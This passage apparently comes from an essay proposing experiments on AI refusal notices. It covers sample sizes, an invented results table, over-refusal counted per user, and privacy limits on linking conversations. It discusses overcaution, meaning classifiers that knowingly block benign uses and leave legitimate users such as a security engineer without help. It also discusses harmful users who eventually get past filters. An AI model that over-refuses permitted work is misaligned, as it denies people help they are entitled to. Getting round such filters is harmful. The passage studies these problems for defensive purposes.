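The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the worked example, 18% of blocked harmful requests eventually succeed on the same service. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, a company would need about 2,400 blocked harmful users for each notice, and more if its labels were unreliable. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

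| | Short notice | Notice with a suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked harmful users who never got the material on this service | 82% | 81% |
| Blocked harmless users who got what they needed | 45% | 70% |

Here the second notice helps many more harmless users. With 2,400 harmful users in each group, the one-point difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with harmful users succeeding about three points more often with the second notice. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what they were asking for, since a company might accept it for lock-picking but not for nerve gas.

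System cards already report both kinds of error together, but they count them one prompt at a time. That can exaggerate both how much a filter hinders harmless users and how much it protects against harmful ones. If a model refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless users and 30 of them explain themselves and get an answer, the over-refusal rate is 5%, but only 2% leave without what they needed. The 30 who got an answer still lost some time, so the company should report the delay too.

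The company also has to count the harmless users it blocks on purpose. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block, and it says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. A security engineer blocked for this reason can't finish the job, but the block doesn't count as a false positive.

### Privacy and ethics

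Following people across conversations means recording which of their requests were refused, and some of those requests will concern suicide, sexual interests or illness. Akhawe and Felt protected browser users' privacy by not recording which sites they visited. As a result, the researchers couldn't identify false alarms or, in Firefox, tell one user from another. Researchers studying refusals would need to collect more than that, because they can't judge a request without reading it.

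Asking for permission would be the most respectful approach, but people planning a crime are unlikely to volunteer, so the study could describe harmless users fairly well but would miss many of the people the filter is for. Companies already link some activity for safety. For example, one OpenAI safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. Using existing links to count outcomes would intrude less than creating new ones, though people who accept monitoring for abuse haven't necessarily agreed to be research subjects.

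Researchers using public logs have adopted some sensible limits. Deshmukh and colleagues paraphrased their examples and did not try to identify anyone. Kireyev reported results almost entirely for large groups and released labels without the text of the conversations. He acknowledges that people who agreed to share their chats hadn't specifically expected this kind of research. A company could add temporary identifiers, delete the links after a few weeks and let an outside body check the analysis.

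Every notice in an experiment should be true, and none should leave out help that someone may urgently need, such as a crisis line after a message about suicide. Hidden refusals would be a poor comparison because they mislead users. In a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic called its invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff", though it said that visible ones are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives. A company could test part of that claim without hiding refusals by comparing a notice that names the general category with one that gives more detail.

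Anthropic also invites users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form. These reports could help reviewers label harmless requests, but they can't replace a random sample, because many people won't report mistakes and attackers can file reports too.

If an experiment shows that one notice is helping people obtain dangerous material, the company should stop using that notice without waiting for the experiment to end. The company also has to decide how much to publish. Success rates for each narrow type of request would help outsiders judge the filter, but they would also show attackers where it is weakest. Companies could publish figures for broad categories and give the details to independent testers.
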